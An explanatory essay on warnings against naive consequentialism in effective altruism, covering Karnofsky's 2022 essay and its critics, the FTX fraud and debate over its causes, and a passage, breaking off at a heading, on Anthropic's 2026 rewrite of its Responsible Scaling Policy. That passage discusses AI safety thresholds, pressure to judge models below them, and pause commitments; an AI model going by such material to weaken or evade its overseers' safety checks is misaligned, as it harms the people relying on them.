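# Warnings against naive consequentialism in effective altruism and AI safety

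## Karnofsky's argument that maximizing is dangerous

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. They give to charities, choose careers and fund research to address problems such as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many lean towards consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes makes acts right or wrong, and particularly towards utilitarianism, the version in which an outcome's value is the total wellbeing of everyone affected. EA does not require either view. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, that he meant to take only two insights from the utilitarians: that helping others is a central part of a moral life, and that saving ten lives matters ten times as much as saving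 one.

A naive consequentialist chooses each act by their own estimate of its results, and overrides ordinary moral rules when they expect that to produce better results. Hardly any philosopher defends this, because a standard of rightness, which determines which act is right, is different from a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. Ord gives the example of someone who wants a happy life and so asks each morning which cereal would make them happiest and whether slower chewing would help. They will probably end up less happy than someone who simply eats. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism.

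A sophisticated consequentialist still judges acts by their results, but decides how to act by relying on whatever rules, habits and character traits tend to produce good results. These may include integrity constraints, which are rules such as "do not deceive" or "keep promises" that a person follows even when breaking them seems to do more good. Ord calls the mistake of using the utilitarian standard to make everyday decisions "naive utilitarianism", and he points out that utilitarian philosophers have never endorsed it.

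Why, then, warn anyone? A much-cited answer came from Holden Karnofsky, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022).

### The essay of September 2022

Karnofsky criticized effective altruism (EA) as an insider. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply, and then Open Philanthropy, which has made billions of dollars in grants. Since January 2025 he has worked at the AI company Anthropic. His essay appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, two months before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. For years he had thought that EA's core ideas were solid and that critics should focus on the community instead, but he had changed his mind by the time he wrote the essay.

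Karnofsky argues that maximizing X means putting everything else aside for X, so a maximizer will damage or neglect other things, including some whose importance they have not noticed. He thinks this is dangerous unless the maximizer is very sure of having the right X. EAs can't be that sure, he argues, because they want to maximize the good but can neither define it nor measure it reliably, and they disagree massively about it among themselves. What they are trying to maximize is therefore probably at least a little wrong. Karnofsky notes that this resembles a worry about AI, that a powerful system maximizing not quite the right thing would be close to the worst case.

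Karnofsky argues that the instruction to do the most good sets no limit on how far to go, so restraint has to come from outside it. He asks EAs to keep supplying that restraint through pluralism, which means caring about several things at once, and moderation, his word for pursuing a goal within limits set by other values and ordinary norms.

He then says that an EA without such limits would be bitterly divided. Some EAs think a future with more people is better, while others, who prioritize preventing suffering, think nearly the opposite. Maximizers on the two sides would have to treat each other as adversaries. EAs without such limits might also be bad friends, who do not show up when it is inconvenient, and narrow thinkers, who have no interest in anything irrelevant to what they are maximizing. Karnofsky doubts that any calculation can reproduce all the rules of thumb that people use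 to be decent.

Low integrity is the harm that matters most for what came later. Karnofsky finds it unclear at best whether a utilitarian should be honest when honesty will bring in fewer donations, or keep a promise that ties them to a project they no longer think best. If 80 percent of utilitarian EAs thought their theory supported honesty and integrity and 20 percent thought it did not, he says, the community would still be unusually deceptive.

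A simple calculation, which is not Karnofsky's, illustrates why a fifth is a lot. If five such people are picked at random, the chance that at least one of them thinks deception acceptable is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). In a group of ten it is 89 percent. Real groups do not form at random, and a person who thinks deception permissible may never practise it. But the calculation also bears on Karnofsky's further point that integrity works better where it is common. Someone who trusts a single stranger from this population comes out ahead on average if the loss from betrayal is less than four times the gain from cooperation. If they must trust five at once, and one deceiver ruins the project, the loss must be less than about half the gain, which gives honest members reason to become guarded themselves.

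Karnofsky thought in 2022 that the dangers he described had mostly not materialised in EA. He did see such behaviour there, but no more of it than in comparable communities, which is a modest standard. He also thought EAs had unusually high integrity, "more despite utilitarianism than because of it." He attributed this to the people themselves, most of whom wrote like maximizers but did not act like them. They took a job at an organisation with an ambitious mission and respectable methods, gave away an unusual share of their income, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived as they would have anyway. But he was nervous that people in some circles had begun to show off how little moderation they accepted.

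All this is Karnofsky's impression as a well-placed insider, and he has no survey or comparison group to support it. This evidence is also the weakest support for his causal claim, since he himself mentions a rival explanation, that people who care a great deal about consistency may be drawn both to utilitarianism and to keeping their word.

### The last few percent

Ord borrows Karnofsky's phrase and makes the argument more rigorous, using a choice between saving 1, 99 or 100 lives. Under the usual maximizing version of utilitarianism, saving 100 is right and the other two options are wrong, even though saving 99 is far better than saving 1 and only one life short of the best. Ord prefers scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts by how good their outcomes are without requiring the best one. He finds the idea in John Stuart Mill, who held that acts are right in proportion to the good they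 do.

This alone gives nobody a reason to stop at 99, since 100 is still better. The reason to stop is that saving the last life may do too much harm elsewhere. Someone who sets out to maximize happiness takes the best opportunities first, so happiness rises quickly and then levels off. Near the end only poor opportunities remain, and some of these add a little happiness but badly damage other things of value. In Ord's example, training at first improves a runner's times, health and mood, but a runner who cares only about the time will eventually give up friends and career to cut the final second. The same problem arises when governments set hospitals a target for waiting times and staff meet it by giving worse care.

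Suppose, as an invented example, that effort *x* runs from 0 to 1, the happiness gained is 2*x* − *x*², and the damage to everything else is ½*x*⁴.

| Effort | Happiness gained | Damage to other values | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The project improves by its own measure with each row of the table, but full effort does worse than half effort when everything is counted. This result doesn't depend much on the formulas. At the top of a smooth curve, a little more effort adds almost nothing to the goal, so any real loss it causes elsewhere outweighs the gain.

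The danger depends on being close to the maximum. Ord came to EA through a table of 108 ways of improving health in poor countries, whose cost-effectiveness varied by a factor of up to about 10,000, and someone who moves a donation along that range can still make large gains. Michel Justen, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, objected that most people who achieved great things had maximized much harder than their peers, and the objection is sound for a person at 50 percent effort. Ord himself advises aiming for excellence rather than perfection. He argues that even someone certain that only happiness matters, who has no "other values" to damage, has to work with people who do have them, and is likely to lose their cooperation by pursuing the last increment of happiness.

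### "Just maximize correctly"

One reply to Karnofsky is that he has described people who maximize badly, since a competent maximizer will not lie if lying destroys trust and trust is useful. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, similarly argued that if a decision procedure leads to worse outcomes, that is a good consequentialist argument for a different procedure.

Karnofsky anticipates this objection and agrees that the harms he lists would be bad for most goals an EA might plausibly have. But he doubts that anyone can make a case for honesty compelling and widely accepted enough to persuade the dangerous minority. In an appendix he considers a sharper version of the objection. Either these harms are bad for the right maximand, in which case proper maximizing avoids them, or they are not, in which case they may not be harms. His first answer is that honesty is good partly in itself, which a convinced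 utilitarian will deny. His second and better answer is that one can consistently believe both that deceit is bad for a goal and that spreading the goal will cause deceit, because EA is a set of messages for wide distribution and the people who receive them will apply them with ordinary human skill. This answers the dilemma for a movement, but not for an individual who can maximize correctly, if one exists.

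Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and, according to his profile in *Why Philosophy?*, lead editor of utilitarianism.net, thinks there can be many. In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, Chappell (2022) compares the utilitarian to an archer on a windy day. A naive archer aims straight at the target and misses, while a good one aims to the side so that the wind carries the arrow to the target. The wind stands for the known unreliability of human calculation in ethics. Chappell quotes a list of its causes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, including lack of time, missing information, self-interest, weakness of will, and the danger that others will copy a justified exception where it is not justified. A calculation in favour of violating someone's rights is therefore mostly evidence of a mistake in the calculation.

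Suppose one rights violation in a thousand would do more good than harm, and a well-meaning person who weighs the consequences always recognises it but also wrongly approves 5 percent of the others. Out of a thousand possible violations, they would approve about 51, only one of them correctly. Anyone who knows this about themselves should follow the rule against violating rights, and for utilitarian reasons. Chappell goes further and says that such violations should not normally even occur to a prudent utilitarian, just as a careful driver does not consider swerving into oncoming traffic.

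A reader of Chappell's piece asked whether a prudent utilitarian would steal to pay for AI safety research if preventing human extinction has astronomical value. Chappell's reasoning gives at least a partial answer, because high stakes increase the potential harm as well as the potential good. A theft that discredits the people trying to prevent extinction does harm on the same scale as the good it was meant to do. But someone has to work this out again each time, under pressure, and the higher the stakes, the more is lost by passing up a real exception.

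In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, kokotajlod argued that integrity is of little use unless others believe in it, and that they will hesitate to believe someone who says the right act is always the one with the best expected results but assures them that honesty always turns out to be that act. He concluded that real integrity means not being entirely a consequentialist. Chappell replied in June 2025 that a complete consequentialist can have real integrity, because a fitting consequentialist mindset is nothing like acting on naive estimates. Chappell seems right that this is possible, but naive and prudent utilitarians profess the same standard, so an outsider deciding whom to trust with money cannot easily tell them apart.

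Karnofsky raised a related doubt in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2023. Most of the "hardcore" utilitarians he knows are devoted to honesty and defend it as the way to maximize utility. He questioned how they had worked that out, since they are far more honest than most of the world's successful and powerful people. He suspects that they were committed to honesty first and derived it from utility afterwards. If so, their honesty reflects well on their characters, but the derivation can't be relied on to convert the other 20 percent.

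### Theories that are better left unbelieved

An older argument than Chappell's holds that some people would better achieve consequentialism's aims if they stopped thinking about them. A commenter called ThomasW cited Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* that consequentialism might be partly self-effacing, meaning that, by its own standard, things might go better if most people believed some other theory. ThomasW explained that people reason in their own favour, and that with poor enough reasoning a utilitarian can justify nearly anything, whereas someone who believes that murder is forbidden has to persuade himself that the act is not murder. Parfit added that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep evidence of the self-deception, in case the replacement morality turned disastrous.

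This supports Karnofsky because it is a purer version of the argument in his appendix, that a goal can be correct and still be a bad one to spread. But it is hard to reconcile with trust. Another commenter, Max Daniel, quoted the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that on utilitarian principles it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. Bernard Williams later called this "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of colonial governors, because it divides people into an elite who know the real justification and a public who do not. Anyone who has read Sidgwick has a reason to discount a utilitarian's public assurances, since the theory permits a utilitarian to give them insincerely.

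Chappell rejects the premise that utilitarianism counsels against its own acceptance. He says this is conceptually possible but has no empirical credibility, and that most people who believe it have confused the theory with its naive version. A comment posted under *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* on behalf of utilitarianism.net takes the same side. Its writer would rather stress the practical reasons for cooperation than cast doubt on maximizing in principle, partly out of honesty, because he thinks the principles are true. This argument has some merit, since a movement that wants integrity from its members can hardly ask them to hide what they believe.

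### Which way the current runs

Karnofsky wrote that EAs must resist pressure toward extremes to be moderate. The commenter Ardenlk thought the pressure mostly favoured moderation. In Ardenlk's view, people want to be liked, grew up with common-sense morality, want families and holidays, and fear being wrong in a way that nobody else is. EA organisations also want to look less strange to outsiders. Ardenlk found only a few weaker pressures toward extremes, such as the wish to seem hardcore and the movement's appeal to people who follow arguments wherever they lead.

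This is a plausible description of the average member, and it fits Karnofsky's own account of how EAs live, but the danger he describes lies with members who are not average. Justen observed that in an EA hub such as Berkeley, where most people one meets are maximizing for the same cause, social approval goes to those who maximize and dissent is hard, especially for the young. Another reader noted that many EAs now worked, socialised and dated inside the movement. The forces on Ardenlk's list depend on contact with people who are not EAs, so they weaken where that contact is scarce.

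Ardenlk also suggested that Karnofsky's two premises might partly cancel each other out. Because EAs do not know what the good is, they hedge by favouring approaches that look sensible on many views and by trying not to alienate people who might help them find out. Ardenlk compared this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI safe by leaving it unsure of its goals. Ord reasons similarly about moral uncertainty. Killing a million people to save a million and one is a gain of one life under utilitarianism but an atrocity under every other theory, so anyone with some doubt about utilitarianism should refuse.

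However, doubt about a moral theory doesn't always restrain the person who has it. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky described people who admit that their theory may be wrong but then maximize expected value across theories, multiplying the value at stake under each theory by the chance that it is true and adding up the results. If one theory counts 10⁵⁰ future lives, even a small chance that it is true outweighs everything else, so the doubter acts exactly as a believer would. Karnofsky said he was less than half persuaded by the hardcore view, so he would let it direct less than half of a large pot of money instead of maximizing in this way. He added that people have to follow some moral rules even when they know the outcome.

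In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky raised deeper objections to utilitarianism than he had in the essay. He argued that utilitarians want to be impartial, which requires at least caring equally about two physically identical beings. But if there is any chance that the universe is infinite, a dollar given to charity has some chance of helping infinitely many people and harming infinitely many. The same people can be listed as one helped for every thousand harmed or as a thousand helped for every one harmed, so no sum can determine whether the dollar did good. Giving some people less weight than others can restore an answer, but it abandons impartiality. Wiblin replied that nobody can justify induction either, yet everyone keeps using it. Karnofsky responded that induction has no competitor, whereas the alternative to a system that dictates when to break the rules is to be a decent person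 without a system.

Karnofsky also gave the case against relying on common-sense morality. It has a terrible record, and early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham saw past the prejudices of their age because they trusted a principle over their intuitions. In the comments, John Halstead added that common-sense rules do not survive careful thought. Everyone who leaves the house alters the traffic and so foreseeably causes some death or other, which means a strict rule against causing death would forbid going out. Guy Raveh answered that people who live by such rules are visibly not paralysed. Erich Grunewald, himself mostly a believer in moral rules, agreed, but said this was only because hardly any of them hold a coherent view. Karnofsky accepts that this is true of him and calls himself "basically unprincipled on ethics." He can tell an EA that some rules hold even when breaking them seems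 to do more good, but he has no principle for deciding which rules those are or how much good to give up to keep them.

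## The FTX fraud and the dispute over what caused it

When Karnofsky published his warning in September 2022, the most famous person in EA was Sam Bankman-Fried, a 30-year-old crypto billionaire who said he was making money in order to give it away. He had founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency for its own profit, and FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. His promised giving had roughly doubled the funds committed to EA causes, and William MacAskill, the philosopher who started the movement with Ord, advised the foundation that was distributing the money. Two months later both companies were bankrupt and billions of dollars of customers' money was missing.

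### How the money disappeared

FTX told customers that their deposits were safe while secretly letting Alameda borrow them almost without limit. When crypto prices fell in the first half of 2022, lenders recalled their loans to Alameda, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that she drew up seven versions of its balance sheet on Bankman-Fried's instructions, so that he could pick one that hid Alameda's use of customer deposits from a lender. In early November a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

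FTX customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

Bankman-Fried is still fighting his conviction. A federal appeals court upheld it on 12 June 2026, along with an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). McKay's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (2026) reports that he has also applied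 to President Trump for a pardon, which he calls "an uphill battle". The Senate has passed a resolution, without opposition, urging Trump to refuse.

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX was a legitimate business that suffered a run on the bank. On appeal he argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. EconoTimes puts the bankruptcy payouts at 105 percent of approved customer claims, but the court valued those claims at the prices of November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000. The price later passed $100,000, so customers who had held bitcoin missed most of the rise.

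The appeals judges held that repayment was irrelevant because Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports. Ord had made the moral version of this argument in 2023, saying that taking the deposits would have been wrong even if the bets had paid off and every customer had been repaid. A naive consequentialist would find this harder to say, because on that view a theft seems right if nobody discovers it and everybody profits.

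### What Ellison told the jury

Ellison, who had pleaded guilty and was testifying for the prosecution, told the jury in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would maximize utility, and that working for him had gradually made her more willing to lie and steal. She also recalled him saying that he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

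If Ellison reported him accurately, Bankman-Fried knew about sophisticated consequentialism and rejected it. Ord had similarly heard that he knew the refinements philosophers had added to make the theory workable and dismissed them as "soft". Ellison's account calls for some caution because she was hoping for a lighter sentence, but Bankman-Fried had said similar things in public when he had no legal reason to. In a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51 percent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

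Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Sam Bankman-Fried over direct messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he more or less agreed. His answer is hard to interpret, because it could have come from a cynic who had never cared about doing good or from a utilitarian who had only pretended to respect ordinary rules.

### A bet on not getting caught

At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted making "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught." An invented example shows why such bets tend to be bad. Suppose a fraud would do 10 units of good if it stayed hidden and 100 units of harm if it came out. If the probability of exposure is *p*, the expected value is

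10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent gets an expected value of +4.5 and goes ahead. If the true risk is 20 percent, the expected value is −12.

A person in this position can easily misjudge the risk of exposure by 15 percentage points. They want the risk to be low, they are often in a hurry, and they can't ask an outsider to check their estimate without giving the fraud away. They are also likely to estimate the risk at a single moment, even though the secret has to last. A 5 percent risk each year adds up to 9.75 percent over two years, which is past the break-even point. Other people usually know the secret too, and three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues testified against him. If four people each have an independent 5 percent chance of revealing a secret, the combined risk is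 18.5 percent.

A selection effect would also operate, even if people's estimates were right on average. If a hundred people had the same opportunity to commit fraud at a true risk of 20 percent, their guesses might scatter around that figure. Those who guessed above 9.1 percent would stay honest, so everyone who committed the fraud would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

The estimate of the harm is no more reliable. If exposure would actually cause 300 units of harm, the fraud has positive expected value only when the risk of exposure is below 3.2 percent. The FTX fraud harmed people and organizations that had never used the exchange, including charities that lost expected grants and EA members whom strangers now suspected of the same ethics. Someone estimating the harm beforehand would probably have thought first of the customers and himself.

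This reasoning does not rule out every fraud. At a known risk of 1 percent, the expected value is +8.9, so the person has no reason to refuse based on expected value alone.

### Do ends justify means?

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He added that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had ignored what the movement had told its members for years. MacAskill could point to passages in his book, to Karnofsky's essay and to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which warned that a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause.

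Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired many EAs, replied that ends sometimes do justify means. Taken literally, his claim is right, and most non-utilitarians would agree with it. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Consequentialists also hold that only ends can justify means, so those in the movement could not accept MacAskill's sentence literally without giving up their theory.

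Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later joined Anthropic, wrote in an EA Forum post that same week that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. He argued on consequentialist grounds that people trying to do good will do more of it if they commit in advance to a firm rule against fraud than if they judge each opportunity separately. Like Chappell's case for following rules, this covers even the fraud with a 1 percent risk, because the person tempted can't reliably tell it from frauds that only seem safe. Hubinger's argument makes the prohibition a decision procedure, so Singer could accept it and still say that the standard of rightness has exceptions.

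Such statements probably would not have stopped Bankman-Fried, since the earlier ones did not. He had heard the case for rules and thought it was weak, as Karnofsky had feared some of the people EA reached would.

### Philosophy or personality

In a talk at EA's main conference in February 2023, Ord leaned towards the obvious explanation of the fraud, that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian who did what his theory seemed to recommend, although he added that nobody fully understood the motives. He was less sure by June, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and suggested that personality mattered more. Wiblin pointed out that many people share Bankman-Fried's philosophy but would never take customers' money, and that pride, shame and recklessness have led people with no particular moral theory into other financial scandals. Ord thought this quite plausible. Bankman-Fried had become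 a billionaire very young, people who wanted to do good looked up to him, and he may have been unable to face going back to having nothing. Ord also mentioned evidence of stimulant use at the company, which can make people take more risks.

Ord suspected that Bankman-Fried might have been reasoning too cleverly. Bankman-Fried had unusual moral beliefs and committed an unusually large fraud, but this alone does not show that his beliefs caused the fraud.

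MacAskill also came to doubt that a deliberate calculation had driven the fraud, as he explained in interviews and an EA Forum post in the spring of 2024. He drew on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who interviewed dozens of convicted executives and found that few had weighed the pros and cons at all. Most had acted on intuition, without thinking much about the people they were harming.

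Another argument against the philosophical explanation is that the bets were bad by utilitarian standards. EA already had a lot of money in 2022, so each further million would have done less good than the last, and Ord thought it "just seemed crazy" to risk the movement's entire future for more. Wiblin said that no sane person who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction would have advised it. But naive utilitarians are by definition people who calculate badly, so a bad calculation can't show that Bankman-Fried wasn't one. The same definition, though, makes the philosophical explanation hard to refute, because any reckless act by a utilitarian can be blamed on naivety.

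The evidence best fits a smaller role for the philosophy. Ellison's testimony suggests that when pride, panic or ambition pushed Bankman-Fried towards the deposits, he had already talked himself out of the rule that stops most people from stealing. It doesn't show that he calculated the value of stealing. Utilitarianism is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of fraud, since people with no interest in the theory have also committed fraud and Karnofsky knows utilitarians who are honest.

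Bankman-Fried's parents had brought him up on utilitarianism, and he was committed to it before he had heard of EA. Ord thought EA still bore some responsibility for what he did. If everyone Bankman-Fried talked to had given him a blank stare, he might not have gone through with it, but in EA he found people who agreed that making ten times as much money might be ten times as helpful. He also benefited from the good reputation of the people who vouched for him.

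### Warnings, boards and character

Some of those people had reason to hesitate. In early 2018 much of Alameda's staff, including many EAs, quit after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that several of them had then warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, that he was untruthful and refused to adopt ordinary business practices. Commenters on the EA Forum added that 80,000 Hours staff had been among those who left, yet the organisation kept promoting him, including in a podcast interview that made him sound more frugal than he was. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said he had believed press reports and nobody corrected him afterwards.

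The warnings in 2018 were about lying and carelessness. The theft of deposits had not yet happened, so nobody could have reported it. Ord had been uneasy about Bankman-Fried, but thought he would cut corners, not take people's life savings. In hindsight, Ord thinks even a willingness to cut corners was perhaps enough to justify much more caution. Heeding the warnings would have spared EA some of the disgrace, but it might not have saved the customers, since professional investors with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake also noticed nothing wrong.

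A board with real power or a competent finance department would have had a better chance of stopping Bankman-Fried. FTX had no effective corporate controls, as McKay notes, and he treated its clients' money as his own. Weak governance largely explains how he could take billions, though not why he wanted the money.

Ord's talk was about character instead. He proposed a simple model in which a person's impact is the scale of what they do multiplied by a number for how good their character is. Scale can vary by a factor of thousands. Character varies much less, but it can be negative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put most people between −1 and +1, with perhaps a 3 for someone exceptionally virtuous. If two people have characters of 0.8 and −0.5 and each works on a scale of 1, the difference in their impact is 1.3. On a scale of 1,000 it is 1,300, because one does 800 units of good and the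 other 500 units of harm. Character therefore matters most in people with the largest plans, and Ord thought it mattered especially for those who plan to gain money or power first and do good with it later.

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. The model also considers character apart from circumstances, but a dishonest executive will do far less damage in a company where someone else has to approve payments. A critic commenting on the talk made a similar point, arguing that societies don't try to prevent crime just by encouraging people to be good and that, if *Time* was right, plenty of evidence of Bankman-Fried's bad character had prevented nothing. The critic was surprised that no leader of the movement had publicly discussed reforming its governance. Ord had already noted in the same discussion that he did not consider character the only improvement EA needed, or even the most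 important one. He had chosen it because he had some expertise to offer and because everyone in EA could work on it. That is a fair defence of the talk, but another commenter reasonably asked why he had not named the more important improvements.

### Whether utilitarians attract bad actors

Before the fraud, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had assumed that EAs were more trustworthy than other people. He still thought the typical EA probably was, but a significant minority now seemed to him more likely than average to deceive. Because these people are hard to identify, he advised EAs to stay cooperative but check up on anyone with influence. He also wanted the movement to watch for naive optimizers, roughly people who pursue a goal with great confidence and few qualms. For example, he suggested being less welcoming to "proudly self-identified utilitarians".

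Some of those utilitarians objected, and one argued that caring about the long-run wellbeing of all sentient beings had not made Bankman-Fried behave badly, and that ambition and callousness were better warning signs. Todd agreed that personality mattered more than ideology, and that many people hold utilitarianism as their best guess without being dangerous. He still thought the theory carried a special risk, because even an extreme environmentalist does not normally believe that only the environment matters and that cheating for its sake is permissible in principle. His opponents answered that Marxists, religious believers and people devoted to preventing rights violations have all found ways to excuse terrible acts.

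Another commenter made a statistical argument based on psychological studies, which have found that people with psychopathic traits give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas unusually often. If 2 percent of the population are psychopaths, and psychopaths are twice as likely as others to be utilitarians, then about 4 percent of utilitarians are psychopaths.

The arithmetic is correct, but the studies do not support the second premise. The dilemmas typically ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, so they measure willingness to do harm for a good end. Guy Kahane and colleagues showed in 2018 that this willingness is distinct from impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing, and that psychopathy is associated with the willingness to harm but not with the impartial concern. EA asks its members to give money to strangers, which appeals mainly to people with impartial concern.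 A callous person might still join for the status or the funding, and there was far more of both in 2022 than ten years earlier. Ord remarked that in the early days EAs knew their colleagues weren't in it for the money, because there wasn't any. Todd's advice to verify holds either way, since even 2 percent is enough to make checks necessary.

Karnofsky returned to his essay in a 2023 comment on the EA Forum. He said that most of it would stay the same if he wrote it again, but the part about how EAs were avoiding the dangers would be much less reassuring. He had raised his estimate of how much harm a few bad actors can do, and he regretted not having done more to help the community identify them. He had had some concerns about Bankman-Fried but set them aside because his organisation had no formal relationship with FTX. He also admitted that before the collapse he had been growing less cautious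 about funding and quicker to trust his intuitions, partly because people at FTX seemed to be succeeding with that attitude and partly, he thought, because of peer pressure.

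## Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

In his 2022 essay Karnofsky doubted that utilitarians would keep a promise once it tied them to a project they no longer thought best. In February 2026 people who share his fears about AI accused him of helping Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, break a promise. He had led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that sets out what safeguards its AI needs as it becomes more capable. The new version dropped a commitment to stop building more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic announced the change publicly and took nobody's money, so the warning applies less clearly here than it does to FTX.

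### The promise and the ways out of it

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had done this because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

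In the policy, Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if models improved faster than safeguards. Scaling here means training more powerful models.

Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the second version also contained an escape clause, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads this as a provision for emergencies, not a policy of holding back only if everyone else does.

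Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. It still expects to delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but it no longer promises to pause development regardless of what its rivals do.

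### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had been pushing for the new version since February 2025, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he took significant responsibility for it. His large personal stake in Anthropic, as an employee and as the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

He argues that a binding commitment helps only if the people making it can foresee which commitment will be right. Otherwise it may stop them from doing the right thing later. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. As most people understood the old policy, the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that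 the effect would be the same. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The prospect of a pause also put enormous pressure on Anthropic to find that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that one had might force the company to stop. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. This is a real drawback, though any rule with serious consequences gives people a motive to fudge the measurements. The usual remedy is an outside examiner. Version 3.0 requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, and Karnofsky concedes that this level should ideally be lower.

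He also thought that a company pausing alone would achieve little, since some competitors close behind would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expected a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe but could not show that they were dangerous either. The company had already faced this uncertainty over biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk, and more than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused at such a point would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to recruit and raise money.

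In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause. A company would stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment research and products, and resume if nobody followed. This way, the company would lose much less if it was wrong about its competitors. Irving also disputes that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an outright one. He argues that a conditional promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. His own plan partly shares this difficulty, since before resuming, the company would have to judge whether anyone was following.

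Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best as a public target. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, partly because the policy got many busy teams to cooperate on it. In his view, they cooperated mostly because missing an announced goal would have been embarrassing, and the threat of a pause had little effect. Mowshowitz replies that this embarrassment depends on outsiders getting angry when a company abandons its goals, and that Karnofsky treats their anger as a reason to have fewer commitments.

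### What employees had told people

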